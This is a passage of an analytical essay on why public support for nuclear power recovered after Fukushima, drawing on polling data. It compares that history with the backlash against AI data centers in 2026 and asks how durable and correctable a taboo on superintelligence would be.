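If fading memories among older people also drove the reversal, support should have begun to recover soon after Fukushima. In Sweden, support instead fell from 44 percent in 2010 to 35 percent a few months after the accident, and then kept falling to 26 percent in 2017. American support reached its lowest point five years after the accident. Both recoveries started late and then went quickly, which is unusual for forgetting.

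Time without an accident probably also mattered. In a talk two months after Fukushima, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon (2011) noted that opposition to nuclear power in Europe had reached about 80 percent after Chernobyl and then declined. He attributed the decline to arguments about climate and energy security and to the lack of visible accidents since the mid-1980s, but he still called British support fragile. A decade without a severe accident doesn't persuade anyone by itself, but one in 2021 would very likely have prevented the change that followed.

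### Cues from parties and leaders

Many people have no firm opinion about reactors and take their lead from politicians they trust. Sweden is a good place to look for this effect because its parties disagree openly about nuclear power. In December 2019, two right-wing parties left a cross-party energy agreement over a dispute about reactors. Axelsson and colleagues report how many people in each political group wanted to use nuclear power in the long term.

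| Political position | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 19% | 22% | 34% | 33% |
| Neither left nor right | 22% | 35% | 47% | 42% |
| Right | 50% | 63% | 78% | 75% |

The two increases differed across the political spectrum. Between 2020 and 2021, support rose by 13 points on the right and in the middle but by only 3 on the left. Among supporters of the Moderates, the main center-right party, it rose from 45 to 62 percent, while among Green supporters it fell. The following year, after the invasion, support rose by 12 to 15 points in all three groups. Among Social Democrats, whose support had barely changed before, it rose from 26 to 41 percent.

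The first increase fits party cues and the second fits a shock that everyone felt, but neither is a clean test. A large Swedish reactor, Ringhals 1, had closed at the end of 2020, and electricity prices were already rising by the fall of 2021, so the right had a new argument for nuclear power as well as a position on it. Right-wing parties also campaigned for new reactors before the September 2022 election, which took place weeks before that year's survey.

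Support for nuclear power among Americans in each party rose most when their own party held the presidency. Gallup found that support among Democrats rose from 39 to 46 percent between 2022 and 2023, and suggested that President Biden's support for existing reactors may have caused this. Republicans' views did not change significantly that year. From 2023 to 2025, as President Trump returned to office, Republican support rose by 12 points to 74 percent, while Democratic support stayed at 46 percent.

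This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gallup polls only about a thousand people, including a few hundred supporters of each party, and chance could produce much of a 7-point change. Support also rose by 8 points between 2023 and 2025 among independents, who have no party leader to follow. On a different Gallup question, whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, support rose by 10 points among Democrats between 2021 and 2026, while it edged up among Republicans.

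Several European groups became more supportive of nuclear power without a cue from their own party, or against its position. Brugidou and Bouillet found growing support among Green sympathizers in France and left-wing voters in Germany. The change was most noticeable among people with no party. Politicians also respond to voters, so when a party and its supporters change together, polls rarely show which changed first.

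Party loyalty seems to explain who supports nuclear power better than it explains why support rises. *Politicized Cognition*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies party loyalty as the main influence on attitudes in Taiwan. Yet supporters of Taiwan's anti-nuclear governing party have also become more favorable toward nuclear power.

### Information and advocacy

In Bisconti's surveys, 75 percent of Americans who feel very well informed about nuclear power strongly favor it. That is consistent with advocates' frequent argument that people would support nuclear power if they knew more about it, but enthusiasts may also read more about reactors or simply feel better informed. Respondents felt less well informed in 2026 than in 2025, yet more of them favored nuclear power, so the change over time doesn't support that argument.

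Bisconti has also tested whether information changes people's opinions of nuclear power. In 2025 it asked respondents which of four clean energy sources was the most reliable, and 30 percent chose nuclear power. It then showed them a graph of how much electricity each type of American plant produces as a share of what it would make running at full power all year. The figure for reactors is above 90 percent. In 2026 respondents instead rated eight statements in favor of nuclear power, four about its benefits and four about safety. In both years Bisconti asked for people's overall opinion before and after this part of the survey.

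| What people saw | Strongly in favor before | Strongly in favor after |
|---|---|---|
| Question and graph on reliability, 2025 | 29% | 44% |
| Eight statements, 2026 | 30% | 33% |

The graph also cut opposition from 28 to 15 percent. People liked the eight statements, which had done well in earlier tests, but hardly changed their opinions after reading them. Bisconti suggests that facts backed by data persuade better than assertions, and that statements about safety may remind people of danger.

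The report mentions no control group that answered the question twice without seeing the material. Some people may have given a warmer second answer because they sensed that they were expected to. The second test partly addresses this, since it also put favorable material between two identical questions and strong support moved by only 3 points. But the two tests differed in year, format and content, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Asking again a few minutes later also doesn't show whether the effect lasts, and outside a survey people would hear from opponents too.

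A French test that Brugidou and Bouillet describe did present both sides. Respondents said whether they agreed with using nuclear power for future electricity. They then read two detailed cases, one for an all-renewable system and one for a mix of renewables and reactors, and answered the question again. Researchers ran the test three times.

- **October 2020.** People split into roughly equal thirds for, against and undecided. The two cases canceled each other out.
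- **June 2021.** The first answers had barely changed, but the two cases now moved people toward nuclear power. The all-renewable option had become 9 points less popular than in 2020, while the mix had gained only 3.
- **June 2022.** Before reading anything, 53 percent were in favor, 15 points more than a year earlier. Reading the two cases added another 5 points.

The arguments had no net effect in 2020 but moved opinion toward reactors in 2021 and 2022, so their effect depended on events outside the survey. Brugidou and Bouillet attribute the 2021 result to that year's election campaigns against wind farms. The 2022 survey followed the invasion of Ukraine and a presidential election in which energy was one of the main issues. That year, events moved opinion three times as much as the arguments did. This test has no control group either.

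Information therefore seems able to persuade people who are already open to it. The pro-nuclear campaigns of the 2010s may have helped by making good arguments available before the crisis. But American support for nuclear power fell during the campaigns' first years, and a campaign centered on the United States cannot explain why support jumped at the same time in Italy, Sweden and Japan.

### New buyers and new designs

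Technology companies' contracts explain little of the rise in American support. In Pew's polls, support for more nuclear plants went from 43 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2023 and 59 percent in 2025, so 14 of the 16 points came before the first large contracts in 2024. In Gallup's polls, support rose 6 points between 2023 and 2025, so the contracts could explain more of the rise there. The contracts cannot explain the earlier jumps in Europe and Japan.

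Small modular reactors are just as unlikely to have been the cause, since only about a quarter of Americans have heard of them. Where people do know the idea, it is not clearly more popular than nuclear power in general. In Sweden in 2024, 33 percent were positive about investing more in small modular reactors, and 34 percent wanted to invest more in nuclear power as such. Another 21 percent were negative about investing more in small reactors, and 26 percent had no opinion. Small reactors were not popular with the groups most doubtful about large ones, either. Only 18 percent of women were positive, compared with 49 percent of men, and people under 30 were the least enthusiastic age group.

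A new design might still change minds if it removed a specific fear. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) cites an experiment on new reactors in Japan, where about 40 percent of respondents were neutral. They became more supportive when told that the plants would no longer require evacuations, but not when told to assume that the country had chosen a waste site. Evacuation was the main harm most people near Fukushima experienced, so a reactor that could never force one would be an improvement. Respondents were simply told that the plants had this advantage, but a developer would have to convince people that it was true.

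### A comparison with gene-edited crops

Genetically modified crops have also carried a stigma in Europe, and the European Union recently decided to loosen its rules for some of them. EU law requires a safety assessment, official approval, tracing and labels for the older, transgenic kind, which contains genes from another species. Farmers in the EU grow only one of these commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 governments have been able to ban approved crops for reasons other than safety, and most have done so in all or part of their territory.

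Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place and need not add anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fall under the same law as transgenic ones. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt many edited plants from that law. To qualify, a plant must have only a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. Transgenic crops and edited plants that resist herbicides will stay under the old rules.

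Need alone cannot explain this outcome. Supporters of the change pointed to drought, pesticide use and, after the invasion of Ukraine, food prices. But transgenic crops, which can address some of the same problems, gained nothing. The timing does not fit a crisis either. National governments asked the European Commission to study the issue in 2019, and in April 2021, before the invasion, the Commission concluded that the existing law was unsuitable for these techniques.

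The new label probably helped. Officials call the methods "new genomic techniques", while opponents call them "new GMOs", and both sides evidently think the name matters. But the label and the narrower category arrived together, so we can't tell their effects apart from the change in the law. A 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, is better evidence because it predates the official label. It found that 55 percent of Europeans supported apples modified with a gene from another apple, while 33 percent supported apples with a gene from a different species, so people were responding to the distinction itself.

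The narrower category therefore appears to explain most of the reversal, because it left out the most disliked crops. Narrowing the category was also easier because it did not require winning over a majority of the public. In a 2019 EU survey, only about a fifth of people had heard of genome editing, so scientists, seed companies and officials could change its legal status while most people had no opinion about it.

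Nuclear power recovered differently, in that the whole technology became more popular, including decades-old reactors of the same types that people had wanted to close. Italy comes closest to the crop example, since its government presents small modular reactors as different from the plants that voters rejected twice. Elsewhere, people mostly accepted the existing technology because they had a new reason to want it.

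### The best-supported account

Two developments prepared the way for the reversal. There was no severe accident after Fukushima to renew people's fear. Climate arguments also gave people who disliked reactors a respectable reason to tolerate them, which mattered most on the left and among environmentalists. Neither development produced majority support in Europe or Japan before 2021, and in Sweden support was lower in 2020 than in 2010.

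In Europe and Japan, the energy crisis then shifted opinion toward nuclear power within about a year. The shift occurred both in countries that were building reactors and in countries that were closing them, and among people on the left, on the right and in neither camp. The crisis also helped coal and gas, as you would expect in a shortage. In Semafor's *Ukraine war makes countries reconsider nuclear energy*, an analyst sums up the appeal of nuclear power as "Come for the climate change, stay for the security". The polls fit the opposite order at least as well, with many people first supporting nuclear power for security and then having climate as a reason to keep supporting it once prices fell.

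The climate argument may not have been necessary for the reversal. France built most of its reactors after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when hardly anyone was discussing global warming. But that was before Chernobyl, when governments faced less entrenched opposition. The idea can't be tested directly against history, because no country has gone through a comparable energy crisis after a nuclear disaster without also having a climate debate.

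Other causes are hard to separate because they occurred at the same time. The invasion of Ukraine both raised energy prices and exposed Europe's dependence on Russia, and a household worried about one usually had reason to worry about the other. In France and Sweden, election campaigns about energy coincided with the crisis. Party cues and prices probably reinforced each other there, because a politician defending reactors is more convincing when bills are rising.

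The cause of the reversal is least certain in the United States. High energy prices came first, but support kept growing after worry about energy had eased. By then Democrats had a president who backed reactors as climate policy, Republicans were turning against wind and solar power, and technology companies had begun to sign contracts for nuclear power. Each of these may have added a few points to support, but the polls don't show how much each contributed. Americans were also much less averse to nuclear power to begin with than Germans or Italians.

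## Whether AI is acquiring a stigma like nuclear power's

Americans turned against the data centers that run AI as they became more favorable to nuclear power. In 2026 more of them opposed a data center than a nuclear plant in their area, and that November local voters sided against data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. AI itself does not yet carry a comparable stigma. More than a billion people use it, and most objections to data centers are about water, electricity and money. Several writers had compared AI's future with nuclear power's past before the backlash started, and they drew opposite lessons.

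### Nuclear power as a warning

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) blames the West's shortage of reactors on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He recalls President Nixon's 1973 plan for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, and he doesn't want the principle to hold back AI too. He believes any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, such as those from disease, car crashes and friendly fire.

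Scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution. Andreessen, who has money in both AI and nuclear power, writes instead that people invented it to stop civilian nuclear power. American utilities had also cancelled many reactors for economic reasons before the Three Mile Island accident, so caution explains only part of the gap between the 1,000 plants Nixon proposed and the fewer than 100 reactors the country has.

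He is still right that excessive caution can cause deaths. More people died wherever coal plants ran in place of reactors that were never built, and researchers can estimate how many from decades of data on deaths from both. No such data exist for superintelligence, so nobody can say whether slowing its development would lead to more deaths or fewer.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to bring the dangers of AI to public attention, told Florence Read of the magazine UnHerd in a November 2023 interview that he had started "slightly worrying" that society might overshoot. He said AI could become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything positive about it, and a permanent ban might follow. He thought this unlikely, and he still wanted people to be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were.

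His reason for fearing a ban was that other technologies may also threaten humanity, and that a safe superintelligence could protect people from them. In outline:

*chance of surviving if AI comes last = (1 − biotechnology risk) × (1 − nanotechnology risk) × (1 − AI risk)*

*chance of surviving if AI comes first = 1 − AI risk*

Suppose each risk is 10 percent. Humanity then has a 73 percent chance of surviving if AI comes last and a 90 percent chance if it comes first. But developers who hurry have less time to make AI safe. If hurrying raised the AI risk from 10 percent to more than 27 percent, waiting would be better. Bostrom acknowledged that people need time to prepare, so his argument is against a permanent ban and has little bearing on a delay of some years.

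Bostrom did not mention nuclear power in the interview. The Daily Beast opinion piece *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* made the connection, arguing that half a century of opposition to reactors had left the world with far less carbon-free electricity. It also dismissed the risks of superintelligence as "purely theoretical and fictional", which Bostrom does not do. Most of its argument depends on that dismissal. The history of nuclear power shows that a stigma can do harm, but fears about AI could still be well founded.

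Some people who worry about AI replied that Bostrom had the odds wrong. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Bensinger agrees that never building it would be a catastrophe, but thinks society is much more likely to do too little. He expects some overreaction in any realistic future that turns out well. The commentary puts the chance of a permanent halt between 1 and 10 percent.

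### Nuclear power as proof that restraint is possible

Other writers use the same history to argue that people can hold back a powerful technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) objects to the assumption that slowing AI would be radical or futile. She lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed. Her list includes nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

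Grace uses these delays to argue that economic incentives are weaker than people think and that even excessive caution often defeats them. She does not argue that all the delays were wise, and the vaccine ban plainly did terrible harm. She also counts stigma among the possible tools, and expects that broad condemnation of dangerous AI work would influence career choices, company policies and laws.

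Andreessen and Grace therefore agree that fear held back nuclear power. They disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify doing it again.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a longer list of abandoned technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states began or considered, but not nuclear power plants. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged, before ChatGPT was released, that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike of AI has since grown, but so has the money companies can make from each new model, which makes restraint harder.

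The podcast Clearer Thinking has also discussed possible lessons for AI restraint from nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and germline engineering (heritable changes to human genes). Of these, nuclear power is the closest match to AI in one respect, because it was already a large civilian business when governments turned against it.

Nuclear power has two weaknesses as proof that restraint works, though. High costs accounted for much of the restraint, and it was mostly confined to democracies, while China and Russia kept building. A country that gave up superintelligence would also still be exposed to one built elsewhere, whereas giving up reactors at least removes most of the danger from a country's own plants. Nuclear power shows that rich democracies can forgo a useful technology for decades, but a worldwide halt to superintelligence would require more than that.

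### Data centers are less welcome than reactors

In March 2026 Gallup asked 1,000 Americans whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area, and asked about a nuclear plant in nearly the same words.

| Group | Oppose a data center | Oppose a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 53% |
| Men | 68% | 38% |
| Women | 76% | 67% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 74% | 47% |
| Aged 55 and older | 69% | 59% |

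Forty-eight percent of respondents strongly opposed a data center, and 7 percent strongly favored one. In Gallup's six polls on a local nuclear plant since 2001, total opposition never exceeded 63 percent and strong opposition never exceeded 44 percent.

Opposition to data centers is also more evenly spread than opposition to nuclear plants. Men and women differ by 8 points, compared with 29 for a nuclear plant. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans are opposed. Young adults are at least as opposed as older people, so generational change alone is unlikely to reduce the opposition.

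*The axis of US decline*, a 2026 essay from Faster, Please!, groups opposition to data centers, AI and nuclear power together. Gallup's figures suggest the overlap is limited. If 68 percent of men oppose a data center and 38 percent oppose a nuclear plant, at least 30 percent oppose a data center but not a nuclear plant.

*How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports the reasons opponents and supporters gave. About half of opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Roughly a fifth mentioned quality of life, and another fifth mentioned economic worries. Two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, above all jobs.

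Environmental worry cannot fully explain the opposition, at least among Republicans. Only 27 percent of them told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about the environmental impact of AI data centers, less than half the share who opposed having one nearby.

Fortune (2026) suggests that people fear data centers more than reactors because they immediately notice the effects on noise, traffic, water use and utility bills, while a nuclear disaster seems abstract. Nuclear power has also had decades to become familiar. Opponents of data centers mostly object to ordinary nuisances, whereas the nuclear stigma formed when people feared a catastrophe they could only imagine.

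Some of those objections may be stronger than the measured harm justifies, which is part of what makes an aversion a stigma. Kiran Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, writes that through 2024 data centers did not raise electricity bills and in some places lowered them. A large new customer can have this effect because it helps pay the grid's fixed costs. The effect ends when demand outgrows supply, so bills through 2024 are limited evidence about the much larger campuses built since. Garimella also argues that residents have little to gain, because data centers are the first big industrial build-out that does not provide many jobs.

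Opinion can change quickly, too. The share of Wisconsin voters who thought the costs of large data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 70 percent four months later, according to Marquette Law School polls in The Algorithmic Bridge's compilation. The share hardly changed among Republicans, but it rose from 55 to 76 percent among independents and from 56 to 85 percent among Democrats. On nuclear power, by contrast, the parties had recently moved closer together.

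### The local votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They favored limiting development in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
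| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved another limit or a statement of opposition | 7 |
| Rejected a statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step that would have helped a data center | 6 |
| Rejected a limit | 1 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a city of 794 people, where voters rejected a requirement to review large developments. About 325 people, three-quarters of those who voted, opposed it, according to *America’s AI backlash will change the world* (2026), an article from the British newspaper The Telegraph reposted by nuclear-news. The requirement might have affected a $3 billion data center planned nearby. The Telegraph's count of 46 victories in 47 votes that week apparently includes six votes from earlier in the year.

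These results exaggerate how much has changed. Nine of the 40 were non-binding, and more than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Local campaigners also tend to force a vote where a project has already caused a dispute, so the results do not show how a typical town would vote. However, Gallup's national poll suggests that most towns would lean the same way.

News reports on the data center votes describe practical motives. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites anger over utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years. None of the measures concerned how powerful an AI system may become.

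### What people think about superintelligence

In the fall of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as fast as possible. In another 2025 poll, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred faster development.

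These large majorities would be a weak foundation for an AI taboo, meaning a norm against building superintelligence that cannot be controlled. The 64 percent combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. It is also easy to endorse waiting for proof of safety when the question includes no drawbacks. Support for nuclear power rose and fell with energy prices, and opinions about superintelligence, which nobody has seen, may be no more stable.

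A taboo would also show in what people do. Several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, which they would hesitate to admit if it were taboo. Use of AI has grown alongside the dislike of data centers, whereas a taboo might have led customers to avoid those companies. People can choose not to use a chatbot, but households couldn't reject nuclear power in the same way, because they receive the same electricity whether or not it comes from a reactor.

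General approval of nuclear power has exceeded local acceptance and outpaced construction. People tell pollsters they want caution with AI and vote against data centers near their homes, but companies keep building and customers keep buying.

### Whether the dislike could spread

Some observers think data centers are already a stand-in for AI. Fast Company Middle East's *The real reason people hate AI data centers so much* (2026) argues that the uproar reflects a deeper anger at the technology. Garimella notes that people oppose data centers whether or not they live near one, which ordinary local opposition would not explain. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed in June, describes a populist movement that sees AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power. The movement has mostly consisted of protests and votes against data centers, but someone also threw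 a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data center.

The backlash may also pass. *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?* (Heer, 2026) contrasts Brian Merchant, who sees a sustained rage at some of the technology industry's main aims, with Andrew Sharp, who expects the anger to fade because movements that gain momentum through social media often lose it just as fast. The November votes, held after both men wrote, support Merchant's view so far, but one election is limited evidence that the anger will last. The aversion to nuclear power lasted for decades partly because political parties adopted it and wrote it into law.

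Developers could also remove many of the objections. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, advises AI companies to apply the nuclear industry's lessons about openness and to meet local officials early. A company that pays for its own power supply and uses little water gives its neighbors less to complain about. Opposition should then decline if local effects are the real grievance, and if it doesn't, that would be good evidence that people object to AI itself.

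An accident could connect local grievances about data centers with the fear of losing control of AI. The AI backlash has had no single disaster so far, according to a remark quoted on The Algorithmic Bridge. Chernobyl and Fukushima gave existing anti-nuclear movements the majorities they needed to change laws. A serious accident caused by an AI system might do the same for people who already dislike data centers. They have institutions to work through because, as Garimella observes, ordinary citizens control the land, zoning and permits that big technology companies need.

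The rules they have passed so far would do little about superintelligence. Under one measure that Bonatesta lists, voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any large development, such as one that covers over 50 acres or draws over 20 megawatts. That rule is strict, since a one-gigawatt AI campus draws 50 times as much power, but it applies equally to a warehouse, a data center that stores hospital records and one that trains a dangerous model. Limits aimed at superintelligence would have to cover what AI developers train and how much computing power they use. A company that loses a vote in one town can also look for another, and one willing town, such as Harwood, is enough for a $3 billion project. Local refusals would slow the most advanced AI only if companies began to run out of willing places, and they would then slow useful and dangerous systems alike.

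*Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes a response to Bostrom's interview from Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles expected society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic measures that help little and lacking the will for simpler ones that would help more. Germany did much the same with energy when it closed its reactors and kept burning coal.

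## How lasting and how correctable a taboo on superintelligence would be

No taboo on superintelligence exists yet. If one formed, it could fail by collapsing as soon as a government badly wanted superintelligence, or by persisting long after researchers had learned to build it safely. A durable taboo is one that survives pressure, and a correctable taboo is one that people can lift or narrow once it proves mistaken.

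The stigma of nuclear power was neither very durable nor easy to correct. It gave way when gas became scarce, although the shortage did not make reactors any safer. It also lasted long enough that crews in Germany began dismantling reactors, and most Germans now want nuclear power back. An AI taboo would very likely have at least one of these problems, because many features that help a ban last also make it harder to correct.

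| Feature of a ban | How it helps the ban last | How it hinders correction |
|---|---|---|
| People feel revulsion and do not weigh costs | They reject tempting exceptions | They also ignore new evidence of safety |
| Lifting it takes a large majority | A brief crisis cannot end it | A minority can keep it in place |
| Every major power takes part | Nobody has to race | No country can show that a safe system works |
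| Research teams and computing centers disband | Resuming takes years | Resuming takes years even once it is safe |

### How norms weaken

Political scientists disagree about whether international norms ever die. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, studied six norms that came under attack. When the challengers were stronger than the defenders, vague norms in stable settings shrank because people reinterpreted them to cover fewer cases, while precise norms in changing settings died because their wording left no room for reinterpretation.

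They had earlier applied the idea of norm death to the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare. Between the world wars, naval powers agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target for aircraft and armed merchant ships. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese shipping without warning.

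Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reexamined the submarine rule and three other supposedly dead norms. They argue that such norms become obsolete, change or are replaced, and that they can survive even widespread violations because they belong to larger sets of norms. The dispute is partly about what counts as a norm's death, since the principle of sparing civilians outlived the submarine rule but did not protect the crews of torpedoed merchant ships.

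A ban on superintelligence that set a fixed limit on computing power would be a precise norm in a rapidly changing setting, the combination that Panke and Petersohn found fatal. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given system every year. After three years, a developer could build the forbidden system with an eighth of the original amount and stay under the limit. A vague ban would avoid this problem, but companies could argue that their newest model was not superintelligent.

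*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case usually clarify the norm and often strengthen it, while disputes over whether the norm is right at all weaken it.

The ban on commercial whaling went through both kinds of dispute. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982 with an exemption for scientific research. Japan kept hunting under that exemption and worked hard to show that it was obeying the rules. In the 1990s, opposition to the ban itself grew in Japan, Norway and Iceland, and several Caribbean and African states later joined them, defending a right to use natural resources sustainably. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the shift on aggressive campaigning and threats of sanctions by opponents of whaling, and the lack of a body to settle disputes about interpretation. Whaling had not risen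 much by 2013, but fewer countries accepted that it was wrong.

*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and others, compares six norms. In its four present-day cases, challengers began attacking the norm itself when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. An AI taboo would be open to the same complaint. Countries without leading AI companies could ask why the United States and China may keep the powerful models they already have, and an exemption for military research would look unfair to any country unable to use it.

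### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

The norm against using nuclear weapons has lasted much longer than the stigma of nuclear power. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald notes that the norm covers all nuclear weapons, including small ones. Some American officials once considered using them on the battlefield in limited wars, but in her account this later became practically unthinkable.

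Surveys of the public suggest a weaker norm. In an experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that Americans were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Most people who opposed using them seemed to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. They were weighing consequences, which people do not do with a true taboo.

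In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 Americans to read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. In most versions, the article projected between 100 and 40,000 further American military deaths. A nuclear strike would hasten the end of the war and kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Support for a strike rose with the number of American troops at risk. Even when only 100 American lives were at stake, a significant share of participants supported the larger strike, which would kill 20,000 civilians for every soldier saved.

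When the researchers then offered both strikes together, some people who had been appalled by the smaller strike saw it as the lesser evil next to one that would kill 2 million. A similar comparison could weaken a taboo on superintelligence, since a careful national project to build it may look acceptable next to a reckless foreign one.

In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use, even by another country. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider retaliation. They also bore no responsibility for the result, and the norm against nuclear use may be stronger among the officials who would have to decide. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam despite heavy losses. Fear of the Soviet Union could also explain that restraint, so the record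 since 1945 does not show how much of it came from a taboo.

Opinions also differ on whether the taboo is weakening. *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, an article posted by the Stanford research center CISAC, argues that it is, while *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025) argues that it is not.

The taboo on nuclear weapons is probably easier to keep than a ban on reactors. A government that never uses its nuclear weapons can still deter an attack with them, so in most years it gives up little by not using them, while a country without reactors has to pay for other energy every day. Violations of the weapons taboo are also easy to identify and condemn, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

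An AI taboo would lack both advantages. Countries would have to forgo the benefits of superintelligence every year, and a government might be able to break the taboo in secret. An AI taboo would also forbid building the technology, whereas the nuclear taboo forbids only using the weapons. It would therefore be more like the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them.

### What could play the part of an energy crisis

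An urgent need could weaken a taboo on AI, as the energy crisis weakened the stigma of nuclear power, even if superintelligence were no safer. The most dangerous source of such a need is military rivalry, because a government that believes its rival is close to superintelligence may see its own restraint as more dangerous than the technology. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, suggests how this pressure could grow: if AI began to speed up its own improvement, the first laboratory to reach that point could end up many years ahead of the others. Gas shortages never gave European governments such a reason to race, because one country's reactors do not threaten its neighbors' independence.

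Ord nevertheless thinks the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. That would make an AI taboo easier to establish than it looks today. But the same systems would show leaders how much military power they were giving up.

A deadly new disease would create a different kind of pressure, because patients and their families would want any technology that might produce a cure, and few politicians would want to tell them to wait. If the ban covered only superintelligence, researchers could still use other AI to design drugs and vaccines, which should satisfy much of the demand. In an economic slump, companies could promise growth if the government lifted the ban, but voters may be harder to convince because many expect to lose their jobs to AI.

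Europeans facing an energy shortage knew from experience that reactors supply electricity, but nobody has seen a superintelligence cure a disease or end a slump. This uncertainty might make people more cautious, but it also lets advocates promise almost anything.

### What could play the part of an idle reactor

After opinion on nuclear power changed, laws and construction took years to follow, and the supply of trained engineers in Japan kept shrinking. This lag made mistaken closures expensive to correct, but it also gave regulators time to examine each plant before it restarted.

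The lag would probably be shorter for AI. Under a ban limited to superintelligence, engineers would keep their skills by working on permitted systems, and the chips that serve ordinary customers could also train a forbidden model. Companies might therefore need only months to resume after a government lifted the ban. That speed would make a mistaken ban easier to correct than a nuclear phase-out, but if lifting the ban were the mistake, work would resume before many people could object.

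Closed reactors that were still standing made the return to nuclear power cheaper. AI has several equivalents:

- **Stored models.** A company can keep a copy of an unfinished or unreleased model and start it again within hours. A thief can also copy it, which nobody can do with a reactor.
- **Chips.** Data centers can switch from permitted work to forbidden work without any visible construction.
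- **Published methods.** Researchers cannot take back a paper that others have read, so a ban would have to last in a world where many people know most of the recipe.

A reactor that has stood idle for ten years restarts with about the same capacity as before, but AI could be much more capable when development resumes after a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause and cause an explosive advance when it ends. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a company returning after ten years could buy 32 times as much for the same money. People would also have missed the chance to get used to intermediate systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, the ban lasts until consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and then nobody can enforce it.

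A ban that also restricted chips and research on algorithms would reduce this danger. But it would take longer to undo and would affect many harmless uses of computers.

### When another year of waiting is worth it

The two ways an AI taboo can fail are not equally costly. If it lasts too long, people lose the benefits of superintelligence for each extra year, including lives that better medicine could have saved. If it ends too early, a system that nobody can control might do harm that nobody can undo. A simple rule compares the two:

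*wait another year if (risk if built now − risk if built in a year) × loss from a catastrophe > benefit of one year of superintelligence*

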